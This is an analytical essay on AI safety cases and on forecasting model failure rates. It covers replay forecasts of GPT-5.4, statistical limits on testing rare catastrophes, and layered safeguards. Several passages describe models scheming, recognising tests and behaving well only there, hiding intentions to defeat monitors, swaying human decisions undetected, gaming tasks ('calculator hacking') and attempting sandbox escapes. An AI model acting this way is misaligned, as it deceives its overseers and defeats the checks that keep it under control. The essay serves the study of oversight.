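A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because users bring different conversations to the new model. The researchers separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own traffic. If F is the forecast, A the actual rate and R the rate in this second replay, then

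F / A = (F / R) × (R / A)

The ratio F/R isolates the change in traffic because it compares the same model in the same replay system on old and new conversations. The ratio R/A isolates the replay error. The two effects can partly cancel if one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Replay error caused most of the largest misses. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed the mismatch. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its replay system, even though it can't control what users will ask.

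A developer can look for replay error before release by replaying the current model and comparing the result with its known rate. When replayed, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 per 100,000 responses, compared with 56.0 in real use. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual 63.4. But across the nine disallowed-content categories, this correction improves the forecast in four and worsens it in four, so a large discrepancy is more useful as a warning than as a correction factor.

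Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to predict. To replay about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies, and read-only access to network services.

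A GPT-5.4 model then classified sessions as real or simulated. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them; guessing would give 50%. The simulation of GPT-5.4 also produced misbehaviour rates similar to those in real use. The researchers used the method to forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour, but they report no check of that forecast against real use.

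### What a forecast gives a safety case

A replay forecast gives a safety case a number that deployment data can quickly refute. Among 100,000 graded responses, the forecast rate implies about two cases of calculator hacking, while the actual rate implies about 35, too many to be due to chance. Operators of a busy service would discover this almost at once if they compared the counts with the forecast.

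The safety case also needs a margin for error, and GPT-5.4's results suggest how large it might be. The actual rate was within a factor of two of the forecast in 15 of 20 categories and within a factor of four in 19. No actual rate was more than 3.6 times the higher of the forecast and the previous model's rate. A developer could therefore claim that each rate will be at most four times the higher of those two figures. That rule was derived after the fact from a single release, so it would have to hold for later models before anyone relied on it.

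Replaying old conversations with a new model works only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such replays would contain none. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities the old model lacked.

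For the pharmacy chain, replay should work better than it does for a chatbot, because doctors write the same prescriptions whichever model the chain uses. Before switching, the chain could give the new model last month's 1,000,000 requests. Suppose the old model made 20 wrong drafts and the new one makes 24, with both models wrong on 12 of the same requests. The new model has fixed 8 errors and introduced 12. This split could easily be chance, so it is little evidence that the new model's overall error rate is higher. But the 12 new errors refute any argument that the new model fails only where the old one failed.

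The chain can reuse the new model's wrong drafts as seeded errors for its pharmacists. This would measure how often they miss the kinds of mistake the new model makes, before any of those mistakes could reach a patient. One month's replay yields only 24 wrong drafts, so the chain would need to replay about eight months of requests to collect 200.

### Trend charts and limits after an update

Every failure and every unit of exposure needs a version label so that analysts can later tell which model it came from. Salako and Muhammad describe logs for a self-driving car's monitor that record the software version and driving conditions with each decision. For a language model, the label should cover the model, its standing instructions and its tools, since a change to any of them can change the failure rate.

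A sudden change in the rate on the day of an update doesn't prove that the model caused it. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation. The largest changes, however, occurred between models.

To separate the model's effect from changes in traffic, the operator can run both models at the same time and assign requests to them at random. If the old and new models each handled 500,000 of the pharmacy's requests and made 10 and 16 wrong drafts, two equally reliable models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction about 16% of the time. The chain would have to run the comparison longer before concluding that the new model is less reliable.

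Restarting a cumulative-sum chart at every model update can hide a slow deterioration. With the earlier settings, a rise from 20 to 24 wrong drafts a month adds about 2 a month to the running total, and the alarm threshold is 22. If the chain reset the total at each quarterly update, the total would typically reach only about 6 before returning to zero. The chain should therefore keep one chart for each version and another that continues through every update. The continuous chart tests the safety case's claim about the service, which patients rely on regardless of the model behind it.

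If the new version's forecast is lower, the alarm limit should be lowered too. With a forecast of 15 wrong drafts a month, a limit of 23 has a false-alarm rate of about 3% and would catch a doubling in 92% of months, compared with 60% for the old limit of 29. A higher forecast should not automatically raise the limit. If the new model is likely to produce 26 wrong drafts a month, expected serious harms rise from 0.1 to 0.13, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable before the chain switches to the new model.

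The chain should also check more often just after an update, when a serious new fault is most likely to appear. If five wrong drafts are expected in a week, a limit of 10 gives a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. It would catch a doubling in only 54% of weeks but almost always catch a fourfold rise within the first week. If the chain has kept the old model available, it can switch back while its reviewers look for the cause.

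## Rare, deliberate and catastrophic failures

The pharmacy chain can learn from wrong drafts because they are frequent and accidental, and pharmacists catch most of them. Developers of frontier AI also have to consider failures that are rare, deliberate and catastrophic, such as a model that sabotages its developer's safety research or helps someone make a weapon. There is a serious argument that operating records cannot support any claim about such failures. Its premises are that the tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, that the rate may change, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, that people who misuse a model choose when to do so, and that one catastrophe may end the record.

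### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a civil aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement excluded software faults, but they think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks. They also don't find the figure excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (if each flies about 3,300 hours a year), and an aircraft has many critical systems.

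Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. At one failure per billion hours, the average is a tenth as long. The last column below adds the failure-free time needed for 95% confidence, calculated with the rule of three.

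| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure | Failure-free time for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 6 weeks | 4 months |

AI developers can run far more copies of a model than an airline can fly aircraft, as in the last row, but at that rate a million copies would cause a catastrophe every six weeks. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole deployment, so running more copies doesn't shorten the time needed to show that the limit is met. Under Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year, a developer would need about 30 million years without a catastrophe. Even a limit of one in 1,000 per year would require 3,000 years.

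Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the required testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program and found that it would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

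They allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for the first failure falls to 16 days. Some AI safeguards, such as an automatic shutdown, act rarely enough to benefit from this. But testers also have to check that each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the test.

### Changing rates, recognised tests and chosen moments

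All these waiting times assume a constant failure rate. But the monthly chance of a catastrophe might double every four months if a developer keeps giving its agents more access. A year without a catastrophe would then show, with 95% confidence, that the expected number for that year was below 3, but the expected number for the next year could be as high as 24. Repairs can also change the rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount, so engineers need a long failure-free run before they can trust the repaired system.

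Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, causes a different problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will observe a failure rate of

r × (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves at a rate of r = 10% but recognises a = 90% of tests and behaves well in those, testers see a rate of 1%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The method may well have made the models more honest, but only teaching them to recognise nine tests out of ten would have improved the results by about the same amount.

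Williams and colleagues measured how often, in real ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reasoned that they were being tested. These conversations weren't tests, so the rates measure how often the models wrongly suspected a test, not how often they would recognise a genuine one. The rates also omit any suspicion that didn't appear in the models' written reasoning.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for situational awareness more directly, with 11 tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considers the results moderate evidence that the model does not reliably act in the ways the tasks measured. But a model that has situational awareness and chooses not to act on it would get the same score as one that lacks it. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers set blocking thresholds and track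 whether models recognise tests.

Misuse also makes average failure rates less informative. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then repeat whatever worked. The safeguard may then fail on nearly all of that person's requests while its average over all users barely changes. A year without incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because an attacker may be waiting for a more capable model. Unlike random faults, attacks are aimed at weak points, which helps explain why engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate.

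Finally, a catastrophe might destroy the operator or lead a government to ban the system, leaving a record with only one event. The upper end of the 95% interval for a rate estimated from one event is about 220 times the lower end. A catastrophe that left nobody to keep records would not appear in any record, however high the risk had been.

Together, these points rule out estimating the rate of catastrophe by counting catastrophes. Defenders of probabilistic safety cases have four main replies.

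### Splitting the catastrophe into steps

Most catastrophes require several things to go wrong, and some of those happen often enough to measure. Suppose a company's AI agents perform 100 million tasks a year, and in 1 of every 100,000 tasks an agent attempts something that would be catastrophic if nobody stopped it, for a total of 1,000 attempts a year. A monitor misses 1% of them, the sandbox (a restricted environment around the agent) fails to contain 0.1%, and staff respond too late to 10%. If the three safeguards fail independently, all of them fail in one attempt in a million, so a catastrophe happens once every 1,000 years on average.

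Supporting that figure by counting catastrophes would take 3,000 years without one. Testing the safeguards separately is much quicker. By the rule of three, the company needs at least 300 staged attempts for the monitor, 3,000 for the sandbox and 30 for the staff. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar tests, in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out of its research systems. If OpenAI counts both the attempts and the escapes, it can estimate its sandbox's probability of failure on demand.

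The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose a small share of attempts would defeat all three safeguards at once.

| Attempts that defeat all three safeguards through a shared weakness | All three fail | Catastrophes expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 attempts | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 attempts | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 1 |

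The monitor misses 1% of attempts, the sandbox fails on 0.1% and the staff fail on 10% in every row, so testing each safeguard separately would give the same results for all of them. To rule out the middle row, the company would have to stage about 30,000 attempts against all three safeguards together without a joint failure. Confirming the top row would take 3 million such attempts. Without an assumption about dependence, the company can claim only that all three fail together no more often than the sandbox fails, as in the bottom row.

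Butler and Finelli made the same objection to fault-tolerant software, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that the system can still work when one version fails. They concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the reliability that aircraft require. A safety case therefore can't simply multiply the versions' failure probabilities. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately written versions can be expected to give some increase in reliability over a single version.

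AI safeguards can fail together for reasons particular to AI. According to the external review, AI systems may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. People who review a model's work may also rely on explanations from the same model. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on how openly a model writes out its reasoning, so a model that hides its intentions could defeat both the monitor and an earlier test of its honesty.

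OpenAI says the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now uses several layers of protection. More layers should reduce the risk, but how much depends on what the layers have in common. The company in the example could check whether attempts that the monitor misses are also harder for the sandbox and the staff to stop.

### Measuring real traffic

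Measuring behaviour on real traffic avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests, because any suspicion of being tested is part of the model's normal behaviour there. Replaying past sessions with a new model has some of the same advantage. A GPT-5.4 model did no better than chance at telling OpenAI's simulated coding sessions from real ones.

Ordinary traffic may contain few situations in which a catastrophe is possible. Suppose one session in a million gives a model an opportunity to cause one, and the model takes half of these opportunities. A sample of 1.3 million sessions, about as many conversations as OpenAI used for its forecasts, would contain 0.65 such failures on average. There would be a 52% chance of finding none, even though the model misbehaves in half the sessions where it could cause a catastrophe.

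The developer could build many realistic simulations of the rare situation, but the model may recognise a test more easily when the stakes are unusually high. The developer would then have to measure how often the model recognises those particular tests, since a low rate of suspicion in everyday conversations is weak evidence of a low rate in them. Real traffic is therefore good evidence about common precursors, but much weaker evidence about behaviour in rare, dangerous situations.

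### Using expert judgement

When there are too few events to estimate a rate, experts can estimate the probability and state their uncertainty. This makes disagreements visible, but the estimates are hard to combine. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is 3.4%, while the geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is 0.1%. Because the two results differ by a factor of 34, a safety case should report the individual estimates and the reasons behind them.

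The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case considered using numbers to weigh its evidence. For each test result, they asked how much more likely that result would be if the safety claim were true than if it were false. They decided not to publish these ratios because the required judgements were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. Instead, they reported their conclusions in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who did this work found the process valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

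Overlap between tests can by itself make a numerical confidence estimate far too high. The reviewers concluded that the 11 situational-awareness tests amounted to only about three distinct tests, because nine tested essentially the same ability. Suppose each distinct result is twice as likely if the safety claim is true as if it is false, and an expert starts at 50% confidence. Treating all 11 as independent multiplies the odds by 2^11, or 2,048, and gives 99.95% confidence. Treating them as three multiplies the odds by 8 and gives 89% confidence, which leaves more than 200 times as much doubt.

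The reviewers found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in deployment. A single probability that "the model lacks stealth" would obscure the difference between these two findings.

### Arguing from inability

An inability argument does not require an estimate of how often a model would try to cause harm. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked that combination. If both claims are true, the argument holds regardless of how rare the attempts are or how long the operating record is.

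The external reviewers looked for counterexamples to the first claim. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. Both events happened because ordinary controls failed to stop a faulty change, and neither required stealth.

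Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The objection applies to DeepMind's argument about scheming even though both events were accidents, because a deliberate change can do as much damage as an accidental one. To answer it, DeepMind would have to show that its oversight would stop such a change.

Inability arguments also leave some doubt, and when the risk limit is very strict, that doubt accounts for most of the estimated risk. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that an inability argument is sound, and the risk is 1% a year if it is not. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 5,000 times the one-in-ten-million limit. Reviewers would have to be 99.999% confident to meet the limit with this argument alone, and DeepMind's evidence doesn't support anything close to that. A developer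 can still combine an inability argument with monitoring and containment, provided no single capability would invalidate all three.

### Where frontier safety cases stand

In its "aspirational north star" statement of September 2026, OpenAI said it wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI says this is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which is another reason to doubt that failure rates will stay constant.

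Following the practical guidelines would also improve failure counts. They recommend live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, alerts that can automatically pause a run, and tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts. Without such transcripts, investigators may be unable to tell whether two failures had the same cause.

By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its models must now pass a safety review before they advance from research to internal use and then to external use. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, so they have some practical effect. Operating data could test the staff's judgement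 only if the safety case set limits on the failure of each protection and on their joint failure.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will work with OpenAI's internal models and systems. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If even a fraction of those incidents meet a written counting rule, precursors are common enough to test parts of a risk model, although the allegation does not establish a failure rate.

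DeepMind published its argument about scheming in enough detail for six outsiders to review it, which took them about four person-months. They could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They also found no numerical risk targets and no estimate of the remaining risk. Still, they called it an excellent example to work with and attributed its gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone.

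DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months. The reviewers instead wanted measurable conditions for reopening the case, such as a jump in capability or a change in deployment. They also asked developers to record near misses and unusual behaviour in operation and use them to update the hazard log (a record of what could go wrong and why) and the estimate of remaining risk. Operating data could then overturn the safety case between scheduled tests, though a period without such events would add little support for it.

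*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, makes the broader criticism that most frontier safety cases start when a finished model is ready for deployment. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, not because test flights don't crash. A safety case should therefore follow the system from design to retirement, recording which hazards developers removed, which they reduced, and who accepted the remaining risk.

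They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, and they accept qualitative arguments. They also point out a problem with calculating risk as probability times severity. If the severity of an existential catastrophe is infinite, so is the risk, whether the probability is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. Their remedy is the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which developers must keep adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

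### Whether the numbers inform or mislead

Critics of numerical claims can point to IEC 61508, which highly recommends statistical testing when engineers validate software for the standard's most demanding safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that, according to another part of the standard, such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A developer could follow the recommendation and present the resulting figure as proof of something the tests could not show. In the example with three safeguards, "one catastrophe in 1,000 years" would be such a figure if the company reported it without mentioning the assumption of independence.

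The argument for stating probabilities is that decisions about catastrophic risk imply them anyway. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, but says a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini likewise consider the aircraft requirement meaningful, even though nobody can verify it by testing, because it shows how much risk the fleet's passengers are asked to accept.

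The company can also use numbers to see which improvements matter, as the York approach requires. If the three safeguards fail independently, halving the monitor's misses halves the risk of catastrophe. If 1 in 10,000 attempts defeats all three through a shared weakness, halving the monitor's other misses reduces the risk by less than 1%, and the company should work on the shared weakness first. It can see this without knowing the true rate of catastrophe, but it has to write down the dependence it is assuming. It could then report 0.001 catastrophes a year if the safeguards are independent and 0.1 if they share that weakness. The chance of a joint failure in its first 1,000 staged attempts would be only 0.1% under the lower figure and about 10% under the higher one, so such a failure would be strong evidence against the lower figure and much weaker evidence against the higher one.
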